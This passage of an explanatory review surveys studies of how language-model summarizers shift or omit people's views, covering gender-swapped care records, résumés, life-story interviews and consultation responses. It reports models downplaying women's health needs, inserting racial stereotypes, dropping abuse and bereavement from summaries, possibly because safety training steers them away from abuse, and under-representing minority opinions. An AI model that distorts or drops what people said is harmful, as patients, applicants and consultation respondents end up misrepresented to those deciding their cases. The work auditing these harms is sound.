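In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues found a drift toward neutrality instead. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to a model. The share of neutral essays was 69 percent higher among heavy users of the model than among people without access. Heavy users chose to rely on the model, so they may have started with weaker opinions. The task also differed, since many of them had the model write the essay without giving it a position. A model may write a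 balanced essay when given only a question and a one-sided essay when given a position. Neither suits a person who mostly agrees but has doubts, or someone like Laura, the emergency patient who sort of wanted to die and sort of didn't.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including gpt-5.6-luna, to improve real Twitter posts on contested topics while preserving their voice and meaning. The researchers then scored how far each post was for or against its topic. Even among rewrites that stayed on the original side, the models shifted the opinions expressed in a consistent direction on most topics.

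That direction may not be political. One model, Gemma 3, made posts more favorable on every topic except atheism, and the topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A general tendency toward upbeat, approving wording could produce much of that pattern, though it would still misrepresent someone who meant to criticize. Eight of the nine models were open-weight, and several of those were small, so the results are better evidence about such models than about the strongest ones.

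### When polish helps the speaker

A person might prefer the polished version. In the essay experiment, heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without a model. They had little at stake, though, since they were paid eight dollars to write on a set topic. Someone writing a complaint or applying for a benefit has more to lose, and none of these studies tested whether polishing the text improves the outcome.

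A rewrite could help the writer. An official with many letters to read may find a clear sequence of events easier to act on than a long run-on sentence. Standard spelling and grammar may also protect a writer from a reader who judges people by their class or education. For example, the doctor who quoted a patient's description of a bandage as "li'l wet" would not have found that phrase in a polished message.

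Some of the changes that make a text sound polished remove details an official needs. Suppose someone applying for disability support writes, "I can't do the stairs because my knee gives way." A model could turn this into "My knee gives way, so I cannot use the stairs," which is more formal and loses nothing important. It could also write, "Mobility challenges have affected my daily life." That sounds just as professional, but it leaves out the stairs and the knee, and an assessor might reasonably conclude that the problem is minor.

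The applicant can at least read the draft and restore the mention of the knee. A patient or interviewee whose words go through an institution's summarizer often can't check or correct the result, which matters when deciding whether the software should preserve their voice by default.

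## Are people summarized differently because of who they are?

A model that tones down everyone's account may tone down some people's more than others'. Comparing its summaries of men and women can't show whether it does, because men and women may have told different stories. If its summaries of older women mention fewer illnesses than its summaries of older men, the model may be leaving illnesses out, or the women may have been healthier.

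In a counterfactual swap, researchers take one text, change only the person's stated identity, and have a model summarize both versions. Apart from random variation, any difference between the summaries must come from how the model responds to the change in identity.

### The same care record, as a man and as a woman

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this on real records of older people receiving care from a London local authority. Each record was a social worker's short description of someone's needs, written during an assessment. The models therefore summarized the social worker's account of the person, not the person's own words.

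Rickman had the language model Llama 3 tidy the spelling and punctuation of each record and then write a version with the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman then discarded pairs that no longer matched in sentence count and length, as well as records mentioning domestic violence or conditions such as a mastectomy, because changing the pronouns in those records would have changed the situation they described. That left 617 records.

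Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both from 2024, and two models from 2019, T5 and BART, each summarized both versions at six maximum lengths. Multiplying 617 records by two genders, four models and six lengths gives 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release on the study, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives 29,616 as the number of pairs.

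The test relies on a definition called counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues originally proposed for simpler outputs such as insurance premiums:

P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a, X = x), for every possible output y

A is the protected attribute, here gender, and *a* is the person's actual gender. X is everything else about the person. Ŷ(a) is the model's output given the actual gender, and Ŷ(a′) is its output when only the gender is changed, to a′. In words, the model is fair to a woman if it would have been just as likely to produce any given output had she been a man in identical circumstances.

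The condition requires the model to be equally likely to write any particular summary in both cases, leaving aside words like *Mrs* and *he*. The two summaries can still differ, because language models choose words partly at random. There are far too many possible summaries to check the condition directly, so Rickman compared how often the summaries used particular words, how often they touched on themes such as physical health, and how positive they sounded.

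Swapping the gender in a record tests only the summarizer. If social workers already describe women's needs less urgently than men's, the swapped record gives a man the same mild description, so the test does not detect their bias.

### "The text describes Mrs Smith"

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between genders in themes or words, but Gemma's showed many. The table lists some of the words Gemma used at different rates across 3,702 summaries for each gender.

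| Word | Uses in women's summaries | Uses in men's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| able | 689 | 848 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

The figures for *disabled* are the most striking but probably the least informative. Gemma summarized each record six times per gender, so 18 uses could come from as few as three people's records. BART had the opposite pattern, using the word 18 times for women and never for men.

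The difference in how often the word *text* appears is much harder to dismiss. Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing him ("Mr Smith has care needs"). This probably explains why *able* and *unable* were both more common for men. Gemma made more direct statements of every kind about men, so the counts don't simply show that it made women sound healthier.

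The indirect style still loses information. In one pair, the man's summary says he "has a complex medical history and requires a high level of care". The woman's summary lists the topics that the text covers, including her medical history, mobility and toileting, without any details. A care manager reading it would not learn whether her medical history is complex or how much care she needs.

In other pairs, Gemma did make the woman sound better off. It described an 84-year-old man living alone as having a complex medical history, "no care package and poor mobility". When the same person was a woman, it described her as "independent" despite her limitations. Rickman chose these pairs as illustrations, and the average gap was smaller. Gemma used about 5 percent more physical health terms for men than for women, and about 8 percent more mental health terms.

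Some women might prefer to be called independent, but local authorities allocate care according to need, and Rickman worries that staff would judge a man's needs to be greater than an otherwise identical woman's. That is plausible, though the study did not have social workers read the summaries. According to LSE, more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but it is unclear which models they use.

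### Left out or made up?

In one of Gemma's summaries, a man in hospital after a fall received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The woman's version mentions only "subsequent health complications", so Gemma either left out her diagnoses or invented his.

To find out which was more common, Rickman searched the records and summaries for 54 medical terms. Across 29,616 summaries, the four models had 1,599,264 chances to mention a condition that was not in the record. They did so 18 times, 11 times for women and seven for men.

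Gemma alone used 674 more physical health terms for men than for women, so 18 fabrications are too few to explain the gap. The fabrications were also more common in women's summaries, which would have narrowed the gap slightly. The diagnoses were in the records, but Gemma tended to omit them when the person was a woman.

A faithfulness check would help little here, because "health complications" is true. But it might catch a problem that Rickman's search could not. A social worker who listed diabetes, dementia and an underactive thyroid may never have used the word *complex*, which is not a diagnosis. In that case, Gemma added emphasis to the man's summary rather than removing it from the woman's.

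Chance could explain some individual differences, since the same model can summarize the same record differently on another run. BART's summaries described women's decisions as "unwise" 12 times and men's five times, a difference that was not statistically significant. But Rickman found a similar overall pattern for Gemma in about 400 invented care records. Even a difference due to chance can affect someone. One woman's summary includes a sentence saying she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which the man's version omits.

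### Swapping race, age and background

Most swap audits in medicine test a model's decisions rather than its summaries. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes research on emergency triage in which changing a patient's gender changed the result in 9.9 to 43.8 percent of cases, depending on the model. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 24 studies published by July 2024, 22 of which reported demographic bias, and warns that studies with negative results are less likely to be published.

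A model that makes biased decisions does not necessarily write biased summaries. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o for bias in both tasks. They used 70 short texts, each giving arguments for and against a request, such as one for a loan or a visa. They varied the applicant's age, gender and background (Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan, European-American, African-American or Mexican). These details were either stated outright or, for gender and background, implied by a name. When asked to approve or reject the request, both models tended to favor women, younger people and African-American applicants.

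The same models' summaries showed almost no such pattern. Huijzer and Chen removed the demographic words from each summary and asked the model to decide again based on the remaining text. If the summaries had been slanted, approval rates should have differed between groups. The only significant difference was by age, in GPT-3.5's English summaries, and the researchers say it could be a false positive.

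This is reassuring about those two models, but the test would miss some of what Rickman found, because a summary can drop a detail that matters to the applicant without changing a yes to a no. Huijzer and Chen also compared length, sentiment and overlap with the original text and found negligible differences, but they did not count individual words.

The largest audit of summaries by race and gender uses résumés, which people at least write about themselves. For *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues constructed 1,073 résumés from standard job descriptions and gave each one eight names that suggested a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Four models wrote 982,656 summaries, each with three factual sentences about the applicant's experience and one sentence evaluating their fit for a job.

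They also had the models summarize every résumé twice under the same name, to measure how much summaries vary when the applicant's details stay the same. Compared with that baseline, changing the name barely affected the factual sentences. It usually had little effect on the evaluative sentence too, but with the three open models, large differences in wording were more common after a name change than after a rerun. GPT-4o-mini stayed close to the baseline.

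In one example, Llama summarized the same résumé for a chief executive job under different names. The summary listed "the ability to direct staff" when the applicant had an Asian woman's name and "staff management" when the applicant had a Black man's name. The first phrase describes a capacity and the second an area of responsibility. A recruiter might not notice the difference, but an automated classifier scored the second as far more assertive.

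Nghiem and colleagues then had two models rate applicants from one to ten. When the models read the résumés, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When they read only the evaluative sentence, these group differences disappeared or became negligible, but an individual's score depended more on the name used to generate the sentence. The table shows how often the eight versions of one application received scores at least two points apart.

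| What the rating model read | Rated by GPT-4o-mini | Rated by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| The evaluative sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| The full summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

One likely reason the group pattern faded is that the summaries almost never gave the rating model the applicant's name. Nghiem and colleagues emphasize the variation that remained, which an audit of group averages would miss. But much of this variation may have little to do with identity. In 72 to 88 percent of the cases where swapping the name changed the wording a lot, rerunning the same name also changed it a lot. An applicant in one of these cases may be treated arbitrarily, but mostly because the model's output for that application varies whatever name is on it.

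The strict format may also have helped. The researchers told the models to ground the first three sentences in the résumé, refer to applicants neutrally and avoid sensitive attributes. Looser instructions leave more room for a name to affect the summary.

None of these swaps changes how a person speaks. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models rate matched sentences in African American Vernacular English and Standard American English. All 19 rated the African American Vernacular English versions angrier and less professional. The models were labeling texts, not summarizing them, but a summarizer with the same bias might write *insists* for one patient and *says* for another. An audit that changed only the name on a transcript would not detect this.

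### From a positionality statement to a portrait

Social scientists who interpret interviews have long worried that they influence the results themselves. They use the term "positionality" for how a researcher's background and experiences, relative to the participants', may shape the interpretation. Many papers include a positionality statement. In one study of Black Americans' life stories, for example, the first author noted that she was an Indian American woman in her late 20s with immigrant parents, and another author noted that he was a white man in his late 60s from a segregated city.

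Because a language model has no upbringing to disclose, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, propose measuring its influence and publishing the result as a positionality portrait. The portrait describes how the model's summaries shift wording, emotion and themes for different groups of speakers.

The researchers tested the idea on 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described their lives as if they were chapters of a book. The interviewees spoke about 3,000 words on average. A privacy agreement barred the researchers from sending the transcripts to a company's servers, so they used three small open models they could run themselves: Llama 3B, Llama 8B and Qwen 7B (the numbers are sizes in billions of parameters). Each model summarized every interview five times. Each summary had five to seven sentences about how the person finds meaning in life, followed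 by a list of core values.

The portrait has three parts:

- **Wording and meaning.** One set of scores counts the words a summary shares with the interview, and another estimates how similar they are in meaning.
- **Psychological states.** Programs score the interview and the summaries for qualities such as positive emotion, dominance, warmth and competence. If *i* is the interview's score and *s* the average score of the summaries, the change is 2(s − i) / (|s| + |i|). A positive result means the summaries amplify that quality.
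- **Themes.** The model summarizes each interview again after a sentence such as "The interviewee is a Black woman." The portrait records how much more or less often each core value then appears for that group.

Word overlap between the summaries and the interviews was about the same for every group. Qwen's summaries were furthest in meaning from the interviews with Black men. Llama 3B's summaries stayed closer to the stories of white men than to those of Black men or women. One explanation is that the models learned mostly from standard "white" English, but that alone would not explain why summaries of white women's interviews often scored as low as those of Black interviewees.

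The emotional shifts also differed. Summaries made white men's stories more positive and raised the men's apparent competence most, while all three models amplified warmth in Black men's stories. Subbiah and colleagues point out that this matches a familiar stereotype of Black people as warm but less competent. The portrait's colors show which differences are statistically significant, not how large they are, and the researchers acknowledge that many are small.

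### Different stories or different treatment?

Some parts of the portrait support stronger conclusions than others because they hold different things constant. The table includes Rickman's swap for comparison.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference between groups may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of different people | The model and prompt | Their stories, how they speak, or the model |
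| Each summary against its own interview | The model and prompt, with an adjustment for where each person started | The model, or stories that leave more room for change |
| One interview with and without a label | The interview | The model's response to the label, possibly combined with that group's stories |
| One record with the gender swapped | Everything except gender | The model's response to gender |

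Faith, for instance, appeared more often in the summaries of Black interviewees. This may reflect a real difference between the groups rather than a stereotype, since 43 percent of Black participants described themselves as very religious, compared with 11 percent of white participants. A model that mentioned faith equally often for both groups would have misrepresented some participants.

Comparing each summary with its own interview helps, but it does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a model gives every summary the same upbeat tone, with a positivity score of 0.6. The formula gives a change of 0.18 for a person whose interview scored 0.5, and 0.67 for someone whose interview scored 0.3. A group that told sadder stories would therefore seem to be treated differently, even though the model made everyone sound equally positive. The greater rise in positive emotion for white men could come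 from something like this.

The study's best evidence that identity itself affects the summaries comes from adding the label while keeping the interview the same. With the label, Llama 8B listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Llama 3B listed perseverance less often for Black women. All three models listed self-awareness or personal growth less often for Black men.

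But the researchers gave each interview only its true label, so this is not a full swap. If the word *growth* disappears from Black men's summaries, the cause could be the label alone or the label combined with something common in those men's stories. Giving every interview all four labels would show which. The portraits also cover 20 themes, four groups and three models, which makes 240 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about a dozen would look significant by chance, and Subbiah and colleagues do not describe a correction for this. The result for Black men is more convincing than the others because it recurs in all three models.

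### "Hatred for white people"

People found some of the most serious problems by reading the interviews. Three psychology researchers (a doctoral student and two undergraduates) rated the summaries of eight interviews, two from each combination of race and gender.

One Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few positive interactions with white people. A model summarized this as "hatred for white people", turning an account of the interviewee's experience into an attitude. This would probably change how a reader interprets the rest of the summary.

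Other summaries left out events that anyone close to the person would consider central. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death. A woman spoke in depth about being molested as a child, but her summary did not mention it. Another summary reported the murder of someone's father in a matter-of-fact tone. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models avoid the subject of abuse. The prompt could also be responsible, since it gave the model seven sentences to explain how someone finds meaning in life, and the model may treat a trauma as irrelevant to that.

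These examples show that the models can badly misrepresent people, but not that race or gender is the cause, because nobody gave the models the same interviews with the interviewee's identity changed. A model might also invent hatred on behalf of a white interviewee who grew up in a white town, or leave out a brother's death regardless of the interviewee's race or gender.

Raters saw racial stereotypes in 8 to 21 percent of summaries of Black interviewees, depending on the model, and in none of the summaries of white interviewees. They saw gender stereotypes in 25 to 33 percent of men's summaries and 8 to 12 percent of women's, but there were only four men and four women, so one or two unusual interviews could produce that gap. The raters had mistakenly believed that the summaries covered the entire interviews, so the researchers dropped two questions about completeness and removed comments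 that no longer applied. The omissions described above remained after these changes, but the study cannot establish how common they are.

### Are stronger models more biased?

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that more powerful models may learn subtler biases, so larger models may not fix these problems and could make them worse. They base this partly on raters finding the fewest stereotypes in summaries by Llama 3B, the smallest model. Its rate of gender stereotypes was 17 percent, compared with 21 percent for Llama 8B and 23 percent for Qwen 7B. But eight interviews with two or three raters each produce at most 24 ratings per model, so the gap between the two Llama models is about one rating.

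*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of models on news summaries. It used a swap test from Steen and Markert's *Bias in News Summarization* (2023), which changes the apparent gender of people in an article. The test checks whether the summary's vocabulary changes, whether gender affects who gets mentioned (inclusion bias), and whether the people the summary invents are mostly of one gender (hallucination bias); lower scores are better.

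| Model | Vocabulary | Inclusion | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.379 |
| Llama 3B | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.259 |
| Llama 8B | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.421 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.126 | 0.056 | 0.375 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.012 | 0.048 | 0.500 |

Bias did not consistently grow with model size. It grew from Llama 3B to 8B and, in the first two columns, with size among the GPT models. But Llama 3B did better than the smaller Llama 1B, and Claude Sonnet 4 had the best vocabulary score of the eight models tested. Claude Sonnet 4 also had the worst hallucination score, but Steen and Markert define that score by the gender balance among invented people, not their number, so a model that invented very few people could still score badly.

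The other audits do not show a steady trend either. Gemma and Llama 3 were about the same size and came out in the same year, but only Gemma treated Mr and Mrs Smith differently. In the résumé study, GPT-4o-mini was more stable than the three open models.

Evidence about newer models comes mostly from tasks other than summarizing. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays, adding a race or sex label to otherwise identical prompts. All three changed some recommendations, but the largest effect was less than 6 percent of one step on the answer scale. The labels that mattered varied by model. Claude, for example, gave Black patients a slightly worse outlook than white patients and Asian patients a slightly better one.

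None of these audits tests whether one of the strongest current models summarizes a personal account differently when the speaker's race is changed. Until someone tests this, a council or hospital choosing a summarizer can't infer much from a model's size or another model's performance. Rickman has published the code for the care-record test, so an institution with its own records could run it on the model it intends to buy.

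## Whose views survive when many people are summarized together?

A summary of a thousand comments can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out most of the people who wrote them, whereas a summary of one person's account at least includes that person. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes an AI system for analyzing 4,325 responses to a European Union consultation on a planned consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act. Few policymakers will read that many responses, so a summary largely determines which arguments reach them.

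Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI could let far more people take part in public deliberation, partly by doing the reading and sorting that teams of trained facilitators do now. They call preserving minority views a "non-trivial demand". Part of the difficulty is deciding how much space a small group should get.

### Dividing five sentences

*Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (Dash, Shandilya and colleagues, 2018) defines two rules for dividing a summary among groups. Equal representation gives every group the same amount of space, while proportional representation matches each group's share of the summary to its share of the source.

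Suppose a five-sentence summary has to cover 1,000 comments sent to a council about a plan to close a shopping street to cars. Of the comments, 800 support the plan, 150 oppose it because shops would lose trade, and 50 point out that disabled patients could no longer reach the clinic.

| Rule | Supporters (800) | Trade (150) | Clinic (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal representation | 1.67 sentences | 1.67 sentences | 1.67 sentences |
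| Proportional representation | 4 sentences | 0.75 sentences | 0.25 sentences |

Rounded to whole sentences, the proportional summary gives the three groups four sentences, one sentence and none. The clinic group is probably left out, whereas the other rule gives it a third of the summary.

Proportional representation shows how popular the plan is, but it loses the objection that might lead the council to change the design. Equal representation keeps the clinic's objection, but a reader might think opinion was split three ways when four in five people supported the plan. The result also depends on who defines the groups. If an analyst divided the supporters into cyclists and residents, supporters would get half the summary instead of a third. Stating the numbers would correct the false impression of an even split, but somebody would still have to decide how much room to give each group's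 reasons.

Dash and colleagues do not recommend one rule over the other. They also describe a looser version of proportionality, borrowed from a test that US regulators use for bias in hiring. A group counts as under-represented if its selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. This doesn't help the clinic group. If the summary consists of copied comments and includes one of the clinic group's 50, that group's rate is 2 percent, so the summary also needs at least 13 comments from the supporters and three about trade to pass, for a minimum of 17 in total.

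Rules from voting theory can be harder still on small groups. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) examines several such rules for choosing which participants' opinions to display. Justified representation protects a group only if its members agree on an opinion and it is large enough for a proportional share of at least one place. With 1,000 people and five places, a group needs at least 200 members, so neither group of objectors is guaranteed protection.

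None of these rules specifies whether to count people or distinct comments. Dash and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their collections of tweets, which makes sense for finding distinct content. But campaigns often ask supporters to send identical letters to a consultation. If 600 of the 800 supporters had sent the same letter, removing the copies would leave 401 comments, and the clinic group's share would rise from 5 to 12 percent. The summary would then better reflect the variety of arguments, but it would be less accurate about how many people made them.

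A group's share of a summary can also matter less than what its members said. One of the collections contained 4,037 tweets about Claritin, an allergy drug. Women wrote 62 percent of them, and an earlier analysis found that only women mentioned serious side effects, such as heart palpitations. Someone checking the drug's safety would presumably care more whether the summary mentioned palpitations than whether 50 or 62 percent of it came from women.

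### Four measures of unfairness

Dash and colleagues studied programs that summarize by copying tweets, so they could count whose tweets each summary contained. Language models instead write new sentences, which may draw on several people at once. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, estimate each group's share of such a summary by comparing its words or meaning with what each group wrote. They call a summary unfair if it under-represents any group's perspectives.

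Their definition allows any target distribution, but their experiments use proportional representation. If *p* is a group's share of the source and *q* its share of the summary, the four measures are:

- **Binary Unfair Rate (BUR).** A summary is unfair if any group has *q* < τ*p*. The tolerance τ is normally 0.8. The rate is the proportion of summaries that fail.
- **Unfair Error Rate (UER).** This is the average shortfall across groups, where a group's shortfall is *p* − *q*, or zero if the group got its full share.
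- **Area Under Curve (AUC).** This averages the BUR over all tolerances from 0 to 1, for cases where people disagree about how strict to be.
- **Second-Order Fairness (SOF).** This is the average distance of the groups' shortfalls from their mean. A low score means that the shortfalls are spread evenly.

The table applies them to three possible summaries of the street comments, assuming sentences of equal length. Lower is better in every column.

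| Sentences for supporters, trade, clinic | BUR | UER | AUC | SOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.017 | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.25 | 0.089 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.133 | 0.50 | 0.178 |

All three summaries fail the 0.8 test. The summary that omits the clinic has the best UER, because a group with 5 percent of the comments can never fall more than five points short. It has the worst AUC, because it fails at every tolerance above zero. A developer who reports only one of these numbers is therefore choosing whether to favor large or small groups.

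Zhang and colleagues suggest a tolerance of zero when each group only has to appear in the summary. But a group that doesn't appear has a share of zero, so it passes too.

They also calculate *p* from the number of words each group wrote, not the number of people in it, so a group whose members write more gets more weight. In the Digital Fairness Act consultation, 94.1 percent of responses were short web forms, while the rest included attachments that could run to several pages. If the respondents with attachments wrote 20 times as much on average, they would supply more than half the text and get more than half the space in a "proportional" summary.

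The nine models in the study included GPT-4 and Llama 2, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. About three-quarters of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair by the BUR. Adding a definition of fairness to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's share of unfair summaries on the Claritin tweets only from 51 to 47 percent.

Zhang and colleagues scored 100 human-written summaries of Amazon and Yelp reviews, and most were unfair too. When a program matched individual words, 95 percent of the human summaries of Amazon reviews were rated unfair, compared with 68 percent of GPT-3.5's. The researchers conclude that people did even worse than the model, but this depends on the matching method. With BARTScore, a measure of meaning that agreed closely with human annotators in a separate check, 92 percent of the human summaries and 93 percent of the model's were rated unfair.

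The test is also very strict for this material. Each summary covered eight reviews, sorted by star rating into as many as five groups, and failed if even one group fell short. A person could easily write a sensible summary that failed without favoring anyone. Still, these results are a good reason not to treat human summaries as the standard of fairness for judging a model.

### Who counts as a minority?

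A 2025 study of AI summaries for public deliberation collected opinions from 3,000 people on ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance and how to change tipping. The researchers then had 4,500 people judge summaries, including how well each one reflected their own perspective. They trained a small model on these ratings to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary, and used it to score 18 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

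To study minorities, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions. Participants who said their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States counted as the minority. All the models' summaries represented the minority less well than the other participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as much as 0.08 for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for one about how AI had changed people's lives. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by about 0.07 in overall score.

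The researchers also tried a definition that didn't rely on self-report. For all ten questions, a program flagged opinions whose text was unusual compared with the rest. The average gap between these and the other opinions was 0.036, compared with about 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size.

These definitions can pick out different people. Someone may feel outnumbered in the country but agree with most of the participants. Someone who opposes tariffs because they would ruin a family toy shop might hold a common position for a rare reason, so the program could flag them even though they would not call themselves a minority. The program might also flag a common opinion because it is oddly phrased. Dash and colleagues group people differently again, by who wrote the text or which side it took. The gap is more convincing because it appears under both of the deliberation study's definitions.

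This evidence is limited because the predicted ratings correlated only moderately with people's real ones (0.50), and the trained model may be less accurate for unusual opinions. The gap could also appear in summaries that followed the proportional rule. Under that rule, the 50 people worried about the clinic should get less space than the 800 supporters, and they would probably feel less well represented. The gap is unfair only if small groups deserve more than their proportional share, or if they got less than that.

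### Does it help to come first?

A summarizer might also favor whichever comments it reads first. The deliberation study's abstract mentions this risk, but the researchers found little sign of it when they gave GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model lists of 500 and 1,000 comments. The representation scores did not consistently rise or fall with a comment's position.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, likewise found no significant effect of order when 13 models summarized sets of news articles. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) concludes that order does have an effect. It concerns several long documents joined together, and a model may be more likely to neglect a whole document there than a short comment in a list. An institution could easily check its own system for order effects by shuffling the comments and summarizing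 them again.

### Newer models

In a recent test of political balance, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi gave models articles about the same event from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. The summaries under-represented the centrist view and over-represented the partisan ones. This fits models' tendency to turn mild opinions into strong ones, but the result depends on a program that labels text as left, center or right, and that program may be least accurate on centrist writing.

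Mid-sized models were often fairer than the largest in the same family. Prompts asking for fairness helped only some models, and none of the remedies fixed how summaries changed the sentiment toward the people and organizations in the news. All 13 models tested were open-weight, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

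Other researchers have moved from balancing groups of people to covering opinions. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes an approach in which the model works out how common each opinion is before writing the summary. This can help larger models cover minority opinions better, but smaller models may get the frequencies wrong.

### What readers consider fair

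All the rules so far divide space among the people who wrote the source. Shandilya and colleagues object that a summary's readers may have a different idea of fairness. They had six people read 50 tweets about the 2016 US election and 50 about the MeToo movement, without telling them who wrote the tweets. The six then judged summaries of 15 tweets each, ranging from balanced to completely one-sided.

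Readers mostly called an election summary very fair if it had similar numbers of pro-Republican and pro-Democratic tweets. For MeToo summaries, the balance between male and female authors had no clear relationship to how fair readers found them. Readers mainly considered whether the summary covered the different opinions, and they couldn't easily tell an author's gender from the text.

This is a good reason not to assume that readers will find a demographic quota fair, but it doesn't show which quota they would prefer. The researchers chose source tweets with equal or nearly equal numbers from each group, so equal and proportional representation required practically the same summary. With an uneven source, like the comments about the street, they would require different summaries.

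The readers had also seen all 50 tweets, but a councilor who reads only the summary can't tell that the clinic is missing and might find the four-sentence case for the plan fair. Readers' approval therefore does little to protect a group that the summary leaves out.

### Rare views in government consultations

The British government already uses tools that sort consultation responses into themes. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), from the Incubator for AI, a government technology unit, tested one on a consultation about disability benefits. The tool proposes a list of themes, officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns themes to every response. Reviewers left the assigned themes unchanged for 73 percent of responses, and the tool's accuracy did not differ between disabled and non-disabled respondents.

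That is reassuring about one demographic group, but the evaluation is weaker evidence about rare opinions. To test whether the tool's errors would change the overall findings, the evaluators compared its ranking of the themes with the reviewers' ranking. They left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of responses, because small changes in the counts could move those themes far up or down the ranking. The 50 comments about the clinic would only just have been included. Reviewers also marked 4.5 percent of responses, or roughly 3,200, as making a point outside the listed themes. The evaluators reasonably conclude that the list missed no common theme, but those responses could contain many different rare points that a dashboard of themes wouldn't show.

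The reviewers saw the tool's answer before giving their own, which probably raised the agreement. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) suggests how large this effect might be. The tool it evaluated scored 0.75 out of 1 for assigning themes when analysts worked independently and 0.93 when they corrected its output, although the two tests used different questions.

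The transport tool also looks for rare themes, which the department calls "golden insights". A point about access to a clinic could therefore reach officials even if only a handful of people raised it. Before any human review, the tool found about 75 percent of the themes that analysts had identified. Officials then read a sample of responses to look for gaps, but the department makes the sample just large enough that it can be about 95 percent confident of catching every main theme. A theme that only a few people mention could easily be missing from that sample.

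## How can a summary be tested for whose perspective it carries?

A test that checks only for missing main themes will pass a tool that drops the rare ones. Other tests have similar gaps, because each compares the summary only with something specific, such as the words of the source or a list of suspect terms. An institution therefore needs to decide which harm it is looking for before it picks a test.

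### Defining the harm first

Changing a definition can double a result. In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, trained coders labeled 754 clinical notes, about half of which concerned patients whose gender does not fit the traditional categories. Of the notes about these patients, 55.5 percent contained a stigmatizing description if misgendering counted as one, and 27.9 percent did if it was excluded. The coders agreed on 92.5 percent of labels, but their agreement cannot show which figure is right, because people can apply either definition consistently.

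Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) propose a way to write such definitions in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*. They say a text erases something when it emphasizes it less than a better version of the text would, and they ask auditors to specify six components. Their main example is a news summary in which a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". The table shows this example beside that of the patient who said the tablets didn't touch the pain.

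| Component | News summary | Clinical note |
|---|---|---|
| Target (what may disappear) | The officers' role | The patient's report that the treatment failed |
| Object of analysis (where to look) | The summary | The scribe's draft |
| Base knowledge (what the text should reflect) | The article | The recorded consultation |
| Background conditions (the pattern to avoid repeating) | News reports that play down police violence | Clinicians discounting some patients' pain |
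| Alternative (a better version) | "police officers shot and killed him" | "Pain still 10/10; tablets gave no relief" |
| De-emphasis (how the loss happens) | Wording that hides who acted | Leaving out the lack of relief |

Writing the better version is probably the most useful step, because it reveals disagreements early. A doctor might accept "inadequate relief" as an alternative that the patient would reject. Liu, Goel and colleagues reviewed nine earlier papers on erasure and found that they rarely stated an alternative. One measured how readily a model named each country and compared the result to that country's share of the world's English speakers, but it was unclear why the two should match. The six components still don't specify who chooses the alternative.

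Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, offer a mathematical version. They measure a deficit as the gap between an ideal condition I* and the actual condition I:

Δ = |I* − I|

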